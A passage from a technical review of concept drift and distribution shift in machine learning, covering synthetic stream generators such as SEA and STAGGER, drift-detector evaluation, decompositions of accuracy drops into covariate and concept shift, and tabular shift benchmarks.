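| STAGGER | A Boolean rule about size, colour and shape | The rule | 42% to 83% |
| SEA | x₁ + x₂ ≤ θ | The threshold θ | 8.5% to 20.6% |
| Rotating hyperplane | Weighted sum of the features above a constant | The weights | Depends on the speed |
| SINE | Below a sine curve | Usually all labels reverse | 100% |
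| MIXED | At least two of three conditions hold | All labels reverse | 100% |
| CIRCLES | Inside a circle | The radius | 7.1% for 0.2 to 0.25 |
| RBF | None (each moving centre has a class) | The centres' positions | Depends on the speed |

STAGGER dates from 1986. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) uses a version in which objects are small, medium or large, red or green, and circular or not, giving 12 kinds. The usual rules are "small and red", then "green or circular", then "medium or large". If all 12 kinds are equally common, the change to "green or circular" relabels nine of them and the change to "medium or large" relabels five. A return to "small and red" relabels ten. These changes are severe, but a learner can relearn the whole concept quickly because it takes only about 37 examples on average to cover every kind of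 object.

SINE1 labels a point in the unit square positive if it lies below y = sin x, and SINE2 uses the curve y = 0.5 + 0.3 sin(3πx) instead. MIXED adds two true-or-false features to the SINE2 condition and labels a point positive if two of the three hold. *CURIE* (2020), a paper on a drift detector, uses the sequence SINE1, reversed SINE1, SINE2, reversed SINE2. Each reversal relabels every point, and the change from reversed SINE1 to SINE2 relabels about 73% of them.

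*Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse* (Zhao, Cai and Zhou, 2018) uses the name SINE for a much milder drift, in which the curve slides sideways by π/60 at a time. On a unit square, the first step would relabel about 4% of points.

CIRCLES is a scaling. If the circle keeps its centre and stays inside the square, a change of radius from r₁ to r₂ relabels a share π|r₂² − r₁²| of the points, all on one side of the old boundary. The same increase of 0.05 therefore matters more for a large circle: going from 0.3 to 0.35 relabels 10.2%. (Zhao, Cai and Zhou print their circle rule as x₁ + x₂² ≤ r, which describes a parabola.)

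The hyperplane generator produces incremental drift. It draws inputs uniformly from a cube and gradually changes the hyperplane's weights, so the boundary rotates while P(X) stays the same. The radial basis function (RBF) generator picks one of a set of centres, typically 50, draws a point near it, and gives the point that centre's class. When the centres move, the inputs move with them, so this is not pure concept shift and can be detected from unlabelled data. *Diverse Instances-Weighting Ensemble* also includes a version in which only 10 of the 50 centres move, so most of the old model stays valid.

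*An Eager Splitting Strategy for Online Decision Trees* (2020) points out that hyperplane and RBF streams drift by themselves, whereas SEA and STAGGER need a second program to switch between concepts.

### The severity of SEA

SEA has three features, each uniform between 0 and 10. A point is positive when its first two features sum to at most a threshold θ, and the third feature has no effect on the label. For θ up to 10, the positive region is a triangle with area θ²/2 in a square of area 100, so the positive share is θ²/200. The standard thresholds are 8, 9, 7 and 9.5, which give positive shares of 32%, 40.5%, 24.5% and 45.1%. The triangle for a higher threshold contains the triangle for a lower one, so D, the share of points whose label changes, is the absolute difference between successive positive shares.

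Many versions of SEA also flip 10% of labels at random. A classifier that has learned the old rule perfectly then has an error of 0.9D + 0.1(1 − D), or 0.1 + 0.8D. The last column uses the rule from the discussion of target labels, again without noise.

| Change | D | Error of the old rule with 10% noise | Labels needed for a 95% chance of meeting a changed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ from 8 to 9 | 8.5% | 16.8% | 34 |
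| θ from 9 to 7 | 16.0% | 22.8% | 18 |
| θ from 7 to 9.5 | 20.6% | 26.5% | 13 |
| Full reversal | 100% | 90.0% | 1 |

Even the largest standard change in SEA leaves about four fifths of the labels unchanged. Ignoring it therefore reduces a learner's accuracy far less than ignoring a reversal of the labels, which makes almost every prediction wrong.

Zhao, Cai and Zhou use a harsher sequence of θ values that starts 10, 7, 3. The move from 10 to 7 relabels 25.5% of inputs, while the larger move from 7 to 3 relabels only 20%. They also built a recurring version in which θ goes from 10 to 20 and back. No two features can add up to more than 20, so every example in half of that stream is positive and there is no boundary to learn.

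### Test-then-train accuracy

Most studies score a learner on each example before it trains on that example. Raab, Heusinger and Schleif (2020), in *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams*, write the resulting accuracy after t examples as

A = (1/t) Σ 1[hᵢ₋₁(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where hᵢ₋₁ is the classifier after i − 1 examples and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer. The method needs no separate test set, and every example is new to the classifier when it counts. It does assume that the true label arrives straight after the prediction, which is unrealistic for card fraud.

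Average accuracy depends on how well the learner can represent each concept, how fast it recovers from a change, how noisy the labels are, and how often the concept changes. In *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (2024), both synthetic streams have a million examples, but the concept changes every 10,000 examples in STAGGER and every 250,000 in SEA. Making 100 extra mistakes after a change therefore lowers average accuracy until the next change by one percentage point on STAGGER and by 0.04 points on SEA. Remembering old concepts also helps on the STAGGER stream, which cycles through its four concepts 25 times, whereas the SEA stream goes through its four only once.

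A researcher using a generator can instead draw a new test set from the current concept at every step. Zhao, Cai and Zhou did this for SEA, and their plots show each method's accuracy falling at a change and then recovering. A running average tends to smooth out this pattern.

### Three learners and one abrupt change

Suppose θ jumps from 7 to 9.5 after a long stable period, labels are noise-free, and the learner only has to find θ.

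A fixed classifier keeps the old threshold. It was perfect before the change and is wrong on 20.6% of examples from then on.

A sliding-window learner refits to the most recent examples, say 1,000 of them, and picks the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on them. After the boundary moves, the old threshold still makes fewer mistakes until new examples fill half of the window, so the learner keeps it for about 500 examples. With a window of 100, the learner recovers after about 50 examples but locates the threshold less precisely. The expected error with n examples is roughly 1/(2n), which is 0.5% for the short window and 0.05% for the long one.

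A drift-detecting learner monitors its error rate. When the rate rises far enough, the learner discards its classifier and trains a new one. If detecting the shift takes 100 examples, the learner makes about 21 mistakes before detection and about five more while it relearns θ.

| Learner | Mistakes in the 10,000 examples after the change | Accuracy over them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2,063 | 79.4% |
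| Window of 1,000 | About 108 | 98.9% |
| Window of 100 | About 60 | 99.4% |
| Detector with a delay of 100 | About 26 | 99.7% |

A false alarm also adds only about five mistakes for the detecting learner, because it has so little to relearn. Cutting the detection delay from 100 examples to 50 prevents ten mistakes. So on a concept this simple, a more sensitive detector can score better despite raising more false alarms. With more features, relearning takes longer and each false alarm leads to more mistakes.

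All three learners are at a disadvantage if the old concept returns, because none of them has kept a model of it. *Concept Drift Adaptation by Exploiting Historical Knowledge* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a method that keeps an archive of old decision trees, chosen to differ from one another. For each new batch of data, the method relabels the leaves of every archived tree, grows new branches where needed, and combines the trees' predictions by voting. The way it updates each tree is similar to the SER repair of Segev and colleagues, but without the pruning.

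Zhao, Cai and Zhou also keep old models, but reduce a model's weight each time it does badly on current data. In their recurring SEA stream, the three models trained under θ = 10 had nearly all the weight 100 examples after θ returned to 10.

### Whether accuracy measures detection

Raab and colleagues tested naive Bayes with four drift detectors. They fed the detectors inputs instead of errors, so the detectors could not detect a reversal on MIXED, which leaves P(X) unchanged. One detector, DDM, never detected a real change on any stream. With it, naive Bayes scored 50.0% on MIXED with one abrupt reversal, as expected of a model that is right before the reversal and wrong after it. On SEA with one abrupt change, it scored 88.8%, close to the 90% ceiling set by label noise, so DDM's failure would not be apparent from the SEA score alone.

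Their own detector, Kswin, reached 86.5% on the abrupt MIXED stream. But across all streams it raised an alarm at 5.2% of the steps with a drift and 6.4% of the steps without one, so its good score seems to come from frequent resets rather than from detecting drift.

In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak (2026) replaced real detectors with an artificial one that raises alarms at random, with a probability matched to the number of changes in the stream. Detection was good or bad by chance, so she could check which kinds of detection error go with low classification accuracy. Her eight measures of detection quality cover missed changes, delay, the frequency of false alarms, the distances between alarms and changes, and the number of alarms relative to changes.

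The main experiment used 500 streams of 100,000 examples, each with 3 to 25 abrupt changes, and five types of classifier. Accuracy was most strongly related to the number of changes a detector missed, and was higher when it missed fewer. But accuracy also tended to be higher when false alarms were more frequent and when alarms were farther from the true changes. Komorniczak concludes that accuracy is not a reliable measure of detection quality. She also cites work by Bifet in which rebuilding a classifier at fixed intervals, without a detector, beat every detector tested.

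False alarms do unusually little harm in her design because her classifiers train on one batch of 200 examples and learn nothing more until the next alarm. A rebuilt model has therefore seen about as much data as the one it replaces. If a learner keeps accumulating data, a false alarm discards what it has learned, so the link between accuracy and false alarms would probably be weaker or reversed.

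In another experiment she compared seven generators. Accuracy tracked detection quality poorly for SEA, SINE and AGRAWAL, which simulates loan decisions, and better for hyperplane, RBF and two generators that place clusters in many dimensions. A likely reason for SEA's result is that its changes are mild, since a random switch between two of its four thresholds relabels only 11.7% of inputs on average.

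The SINE result is odd because a reversal should be obvious. Komorniczak produced the changes in SINE and AGRAWAL by restarting the generator with a new random seed and leaving the other settings at their defaults. In the usual software, the seed controls which points these two generators draw, and a separate setting selects the labelling rule. Those streams may therefore have contained no concept drift, which would explain why accuracy barely moved.

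She also compared abrupt changes with gradual and incremental ones. When a change is spread out, late alarms reduce accuracy less, and several alarms during one transition can help, although the detection measures count both as faults.

### Known change points and simple concepts

These measurements require knowing when the concept changed. *CURIE* gives this as the reason for testing on 20 synthetic streams, and Ho and Wechsler use this knowledge to report how many changes their detector found, how many of its alarms were correct and how long detection took. Raising the detector's alarm threshold increased the share of correct alarms from around 80% to 100% but also lengthened the delays. Accuracy alone would not have shown that trade-off. Generators also let researchers repeat an experiment with new random seeds, or vary the severity of a change while holding its speed fixed.

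The usual objection is that synthetic concepts look little like real ones, and Komorniczak concedes that they may be unrepresentative. Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026), in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, provide some evidence for this objection. They compared several types of decision tree inside five ensemble methods, with 100 trees in each ensemble, on 24 synthetic streams from SEA, hyperplane, RBF, AGRAWAL and LED (a simulated digit display). Replacing the standard tree with their new ones made almost no difference on these streams. The ensembles recovered quickly and to similar levels after each abrupt or gradual change. Assis and colleagues attribute this to the concepts being simple enough for any of the trees to learn quickly. The differences were larger on their real datasets.

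The methods differed more under incremental drift. On the fastest RBF stream, one ensemble built from standard trees settled around 20 points below the rest, and the methods also spread out on the hyperplane streams. So the finding that methods perform similarly on synthetic streams applies mostly to streams that jump between a few fixed rules.

Results can be hard to interpret even when a benchmark's rules are simple. Two of the ensembles did worst on SEA just after the concept changed, which Assis and colleagues attribute to a change in which features matter. That cannot be the cause, because by their own definition of SEA only θ changes, while x₁ and x₂ always matter and the third feature never does.

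A low score may also have little to do with drift. Zhao, Cai and Zhou's method had the highest accuracy on all three of their SEA streams, but on CIRCLES it scored 68.4%, against 84.8% for the best competitor. They attribute the low score to the shape of the boundary, because their method uses linear classifiers, which cannot represent a circle even if it doesn't move.

The schedules are also artificial: changes usually come at regular intervals with long stable periods between them, which suits a learner that resets on a timer. Raab and colleagues argue that in robotics or autonomous driving, conditions such as light and weather change much more often than most test streams do. Recorded data contain irregular changes, but usually no record of when the labelling rule changed.

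## Whether results on synthetic shifts carry over to real data

The designer of a synthetic benchmark decides whether to change the input distribution, P(X), or the labelling rule, P(Y|X). In recorded data both have usually changed, and an analyst sees only that the classifier makes more mistakes. Comparing real shifts with synthetic ones therefore requires a way to determine how much of a real drop in accuracy comes from each change.

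### Dividing a drop in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the domains only on inputs that occur in both. Let R_S(x) be the probability that a fixed classifier is wrong at input x in the source, and R_T(x) the same probability in the target. The classifier gives the same answer at x in both domains, so the two can differ only if P(Y|X) differs there. To average the difference, Cai and colleagues use a shared distribution m(x), which is high only where inputs are common in both domains:

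m(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / [p_S(x) + p_T(x)]

The change in error is then the sum of three terms:

ε_T − ε_S = (E_m[R_S] − ε_S) + E_m[R_T − R_S] + (ε_T − E_m[R_T])

- The familiar-input term, E_m[R_S] − ε_S, is large if the inputs that the domains share were already harder than the average source input.
- The concept term, E_m[R_T − R_S], is the effect of changing P(Y|X) while the inputs stay the same.
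- The new-input term, ε_T − E_m[R_T], is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

Suppose a classifier's only input is a patient's age group, and the source clinic sees nobody over 64.

| Age group | Source share | Target share | Shared distribution | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 40 to 64 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 15% | 30% |
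| 65 and over | 0% | 30% | 0% | Undefined | 40% |

The formula for m gives 0.6 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.2 for the youngest group and 0.4 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.2 for the middle one, so each makes up half of the shared distribution. The classifier's error is 9% in the source, 10% on the shared distribution with source labels, 20% on the shared distribution with target labels, and 27% in the target. Of the 18-point rise, 1 point comes from familiar inputs, 10 from concept shift and 7 from new inputs.

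With many features, nobody knows the densities, so Cai and colleagues estimate the terms in four steps:

1. Train a domain classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that an input came from the target.
2. Give each source case the weight π(x) and each target case the weight 1 − π(x). (If the samples differ in size, the weights need a correction.)
3. Calculate the original classifier's weighted error in each sample. These are the estimates of E_m[R_S] and E_m[R_T].
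4. Subtract neighbouring values to get the three terms.

In the example, π is 1/3, 1/2 and 1 for the three groups. The method needs labelled target cases, but it can work with a sample too small to train a new classifier.

The result depends on the domain classifier. If the classifier learned nothing, it would give every case the same weight, and the method would attribute all 18 points to concept shift. The choice of shared distribution matters less here. Cai and colleagues also consider making m proportional to the smaller of the two densities, which gives terms of 1.7, 10.7 and 5.6 points.

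The concept term also differs from the disagreement mass. For two classes, it is the earlier formula for noisy labels averaged over the shared inputs, so gains in one region can cancel losses in another. The term counts a rise in label noise as a loss, even though no retraining could remove that loss.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they created, using 2018 census data to predict whether people had jobs. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or younger, the new-input term was the largest. Fitting a model to more people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data instead overrepresented young people, the familiar-input term was larger than in the first case, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

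They also used the method to find out why a domain-adversarial network did no better than ordinary training on satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later. They replaced x with each network's learned representation and found that adversarial training had reduced the loss from changes in the representations but increased the loss from changes in the relation between representation and label, so the risk of alignment described earlier occurred on these real images.

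### How common concept shift is in tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the decomposition to tabular data. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has five datasets on incomes, changes of address, public health insurance, road accidents and taxi rides. They trained 22 algorithms with 200 settings each on every source–target pair, and decomposed the drop in performance for the best version of XGBoost, a boosted-tree method.

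The table shows the seven pairs selected to cover a wide range of shifts. R² measures how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across all trained models.

| Prediction | Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
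| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The shift in the last row is synthetic. Natural shifts in the data came mostly from changes in P(Y|X), so Liu and colleagues had to create a strong covariate shift by sampling different age groups. The shift over time in New York was mainly a change in inputs, although researchers who study data streams usually assume that P(Y|X) changes over time.

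Across 169 pairs, concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87% of cases and for more than 60% of it in 70% of cases. (The paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs in which concept shift is the main cause.) These percentages need some care. The paper describes the 169 as pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, but 169 is also the total number of pairs the six natural settings can produce, and the New York pair has a drop of only 6.4. The pairs also come from just six sources, and California's incomes are the source in 50 of them, so anything unusual about California affects all 50.

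A large concept term doesn't mean that a new model would do better on the target. To measure the possible improvement, Liu and colleagues use relative regret, which is the source-only classifier's target error divided by the lowest target error that the same type of model can achieve, minus 1. If the errors are 28% and 20%, the relative regret is 40%. They found low relative regret in five comparisons that researchers often use to study demographic groups, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women, so the source-only classifier was already nearly the best model of its type for those targets.

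When concept shift dominated, the ranking of the algorithms changed from one source-target pair to another, and source accuracy predicted target accuracy poorly. The share of concept shift doesn't fully explain this, because the accident data have a smaller share than the taxi data but a much lower R².

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025) extended the team's benchmark to eight datasets, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Concept shift was still the most common kind of shift, but the number of source-target pairs rose only to 172, so this finding seems to rest on largely the same comparisons. Methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. Many of the robust methods train for the worst case within a set of distributions close to the source. Wang and colleagues found that the type of model and the tuning mattered more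 than the shape or size of that set.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers more fields, with 15 two-class tasks from finance, education, public policy, health care and voting. It excludes simulated data and tests 19 methods. Accuracy fell by 34.5 points for predicting students' answers at new schools, by 22.6 points for home-equity loans in a different risk class, and by 6.3 points for predicting deaths in intensive care among patients with a different type of insurance. Income prediction lost only 1.3 points in a new region, compared with 10.3 points in Liu and colleagues' move from California to Puerto Rico. Benchmarks on the same subject can therefore show very different losses depending on which places they compare.

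Gardner and colleagues included a task only if well-tuned models had a statistically significant gap, so TableShift can't be used to estimate how often a shift does harm. They also did not set out to separate the kinds of shift. They found that source accuracy and the change in class frequencies together explain 99% of the variation in target accuracy, but more than one kind of shift could explain this result. In the clinic, the share of positives changed both at the branch with different patients (covariate shift) and after the new guideline (concept shift). Methods designed for a change in class frequencies did not close the gaps, which suggests that something else had changed too.

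Results from the two benchmarks seem to conflict on whether high source accuracy predicts high target accuracy. Gardner and colleagues report a linear trend with a correlation of 0.81, but they pool 15 tasks, and easy tasks tend to be easy in both domains. Liu and colleagues compare models within a single source-target pair, which is closer to the choice a practitioner faces. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the relation known from older models also holds for nine recent pretrained ones.

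### Student models over five years

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* studies models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, using data from an online learning platform for the five academic years from 2019–20 to 2023–24. The New York comparison in WhyShift, by contrast, has only two dates.

The number of records varied more than twentyfold between years, so the researchers drew ten samples of 50,000 completed assignments from each year. They trained models on one sample at a time, then tested them on the other nine from the same year and on one sample from each later year. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for random guessing).

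All five models got worse with age. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a model from the 1990s with about 2,000 parameters, lost about 0.03. A logistic regression on each student's past successes and failures lost about 0.05. SAKT-E, an attention-based neural network with 12.4 million parameters, lost the most, about 0.17.

The researchers conclude that complex models degrade faster over time, but size alone doesn't explain the results. A recurrent network with 734,000 parameters had the smallest rise in log loss, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, while a version of the attention model with only 263,000 parameters declined much more. SAKT-E also takes the individual exercise as input, whereas the other models take the skill that the exercise practises. An exercise that was rare in the training year is an unfamiliar input to SAKT-E even if the skill is familiar, so part of its decline may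 be due to covariate shift.

The study calls the decline concept drift, but its design cannot rule out a change in P(X). The number of students fell from 228,000 to 51,000, and the share of correct answers fell from 72.8% to 66.0%. The decline could reflect a change in how the same students learned or a change in who used the platform. Cai and colleagues' decomposition could help separate these explanations, and the samples are public.

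Some models appeared to stop getting worse after three or four years, but this is also uncertain. The five years of data include only one pair of years that are four years apart, 2019–20 and 2023–24, and 2019–20 includes the start of the pandemic.

### A changed rule or a missing variable

P(Y|X) can differ between domains even though the same process produces the labels in both. Let U be a variable that affects the label but isn't among the recorded features. Then

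P(Y|x) = Σ_u P(Y|x, u) P(u|x)

and a change in P(u|x) is enough to change P(Y|x).

Suppose that, among people with identical recorded features, 80% of those with a degree and 40% of those without one have a job. If 20% have a degree in the source and 60% in the target, the share with a job rises from 48% to 64%, and the best prediction changes from "no job" to "job". A classifier trained only on the source predicts "no job" for all of them, so its error is 48% in the source and 64% in the target. If the data also include degrees, the best classifier predicts "job" for graduates and "no job" for everyone else. Its error is 36% in the source and 28% in the target, and the only remaining shift is the larger share of graduates, which is a covariate shift.

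Cai and colleagues produced concept shift with real data by leaving education out of a model that predicted employment. They trained the model on data from West Virginia, where people tend to have less schooling than in Maryland. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and concept shift was a major part of the drop. When they put education back, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

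Liu and colleagues had to find the missing variable themselves. They fitted one model to California and another to Puerto Rico on the shared distribution, then trained a small decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most. This was among college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. They guessed that language mattered in these jobs and added each person's English proficiency from the census records. This reduced the drop in accuracy from about 10 points to about 2. Adding the same feature did not significantly improve a model moved from California to South Dakota.

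When no such variable is available, the tree can still be used to choose which cases to label. Adding 250 labelled cases from the region of greatest disagreement improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 labelled cases chosen at random.

The clinic's new guideline is different, because no further measurement of the patients would reveal it. If the data recorded which guideline was in force, P(Y|X, guideline) would be the same in both domains. But every source case would carry the old value, so a classifier could not learn how the new one affects the labels. Measuring a missing variable turns concept shift into covariate shift, but source data can correct that shift only if the target's values of the variable also occur in the source. California, for example, presumably has enough people with limited English for a model to learn how limited English affects income.

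This also limits what noise-free benchmarks can represent. If x alone determines the label in the source, then every value of U that occurs there with x leads to the same label, and mixing those values in new proportions changes nothing. A missing variable of this kind matters only where the source labels are noisy. A displaced or inverted box with clean labels is therefore a model of a changed rule. The decomposition cannot tell the two apart, so nobody knows how many of the WhyShift pairs resemble the box. (The same doubt applies to the large concept term that Chen and Xia found for enzyme families.)

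Missing variables also tend to make several kinds of shift occur together. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that affect both the inputs and the label. If a confounder's distribution changes, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once.

In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, Y rises with X within every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. Invariant risk minimization and two other robust methods made similar errors. The regression recovered the correct direction when the researchers added summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, which carry information about the confounder. Adding a feature correlated with the confounder improved the predictions further.

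A feature that has no effect on the label can still stand in for a missing variable that does. This may explain why, in a study of 16 tabular datasets, models that used every available feature did better in new domains than models restricted to the causes of the label. In ColoredMNIST, by contrast, the extra feature is colour, and a classifier that relies on it fails in the target domain. Results on that benchmark favour discarding unstable features, which may be a poor choice for census data.

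### Training on synthetic drift

Synthetic shifts can also be used to train models. TabPFN is a transformer trained on millions of artificial datasets to make predictions from tables. It takes a labelled table and some unlabelled rows and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained a version on artificial datasets that change over time.

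Each dataset comes from a random causal model, a network in which some variables determine others. A second random network takes time as input and changes the strength of some of the connections in the first. The resulting data can contain covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a combination. The transformer receives labelled rows from several periods, each with its date, and learns to predict labels in later periods.

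Helli and colleagues tested the model on eight synthetic and ten real datasets and report that it outperformed the alternatives on both. Its accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest baselines, and its AUC was 0.832, compared with 0.786. This is some of the better evidence that training on synthetic drift can help on real data, but it is limited to shifts that continue a trend already visible in dated, labelled examples, such as a boundary that has turned a little every year. The two-worlds argument still applies to a rule that changes without warning.

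A later test on other data was less encouraging. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) compares standard TabPFN with the drift-resilient version on a benchmark of covariate shifts, and uses a statistical test to decide whether a shift raised the error. The shift harmed the drift-resilient model on every dataset where it harmed the standard one. The paper argues that no fixed set of training datasets can prepare a model for every covariate shift, because a bias that helps with one family of shifts must hurt performance on another. It proposes a method for detecting harmful shift and concludes that detection is more dependable than adaptation.

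The two results are compatible because Helli and colleagues trained their model on gradual changes over time, and the later benchmark mostly tests something else. Together, they suggest that training on synthetic drift helps when real drift resembles it.

Another option is to freeze the pretrained model and update its inputs. *StreamTab* (2026) does this to predict which members of a network will interact next, updating the features and labelled examples it gives the model as new interactions arrive. This requires no assumption about how the rule linking features to labels will change, but it needs a steady supply of recent labels.

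### Known causes, unknown frequencies

Researchers can defend their use of artificial shifts by pointing out that they need to know the right answer. Cai and colleagues could check their decomposition only because they knew which shift they had created. Helli and colleagues similarly say that their eight toy datasets let them examine the model's behavior in detail. They concede that real data probably don't follow any of their causal models exactly, but they find the approximation useful.

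The designer of a synthetic benchmark can also set the severity of a shift, which an analyst of real data has to estimate. Nobody knows, for example, exactly how many Puerto Ricans have a best predicted label that differs from the one for Californians with the same features. Controlling the severity and type of shift also lets researchers test which repair works best for which shift. Refitting thresholds did best on displaced boxes, for instance, while growing new branches did best on rotated ones. The changing rankings of methods in WhyShift support the idea that the best method depends on the shift, but they don't confirm these particular matches, because nobody has sorted real concept shifts into displacements and rotations.

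Synthetic generators cannot show how often each kind of shift occurs in real data. WhyShift provides some evidence of these frequencies in economic and traffic data. Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

Gardner and colleagues write that almost all real shifts combine changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) in unknown proportions, and *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes changes over time in the same way. Of the 16.5 points lost between Nebraska and Louisiana, about 10 came from concept shift and 6 from changes in the inputs. A method that perfectly corrected pure rotations would not recover those 6 points.

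Low-dimensional examples also miss how little the source and target may overlap when there are many features. Suppose the inputs have independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and the mean of each feature differs by 0.5 between the domains. With one feature, the domains overlap almost completely, and the best domain classifier is right only 59.9% of the time, but with 100 features it is right 99.4% of the time. Few inputs are then common in both domains, so the decomposition depends on a few heavily weighted cases, and performance on the target depends mostly on how the classifier extrapolates. Correlations between real features usually make the problem milder, but a benchmark with two or three features cannot show by how much.

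A compromise is to impose a known change on real data, as Cai and colleagues did when they removed education from the census records. The remaining features keep their real correlations, and the experimenter knows what caused the shift and how to repair it. But the experimenter still chooses what to remove, and a missing education column may be much easier to diagnose than a variable nobody has thought to record.
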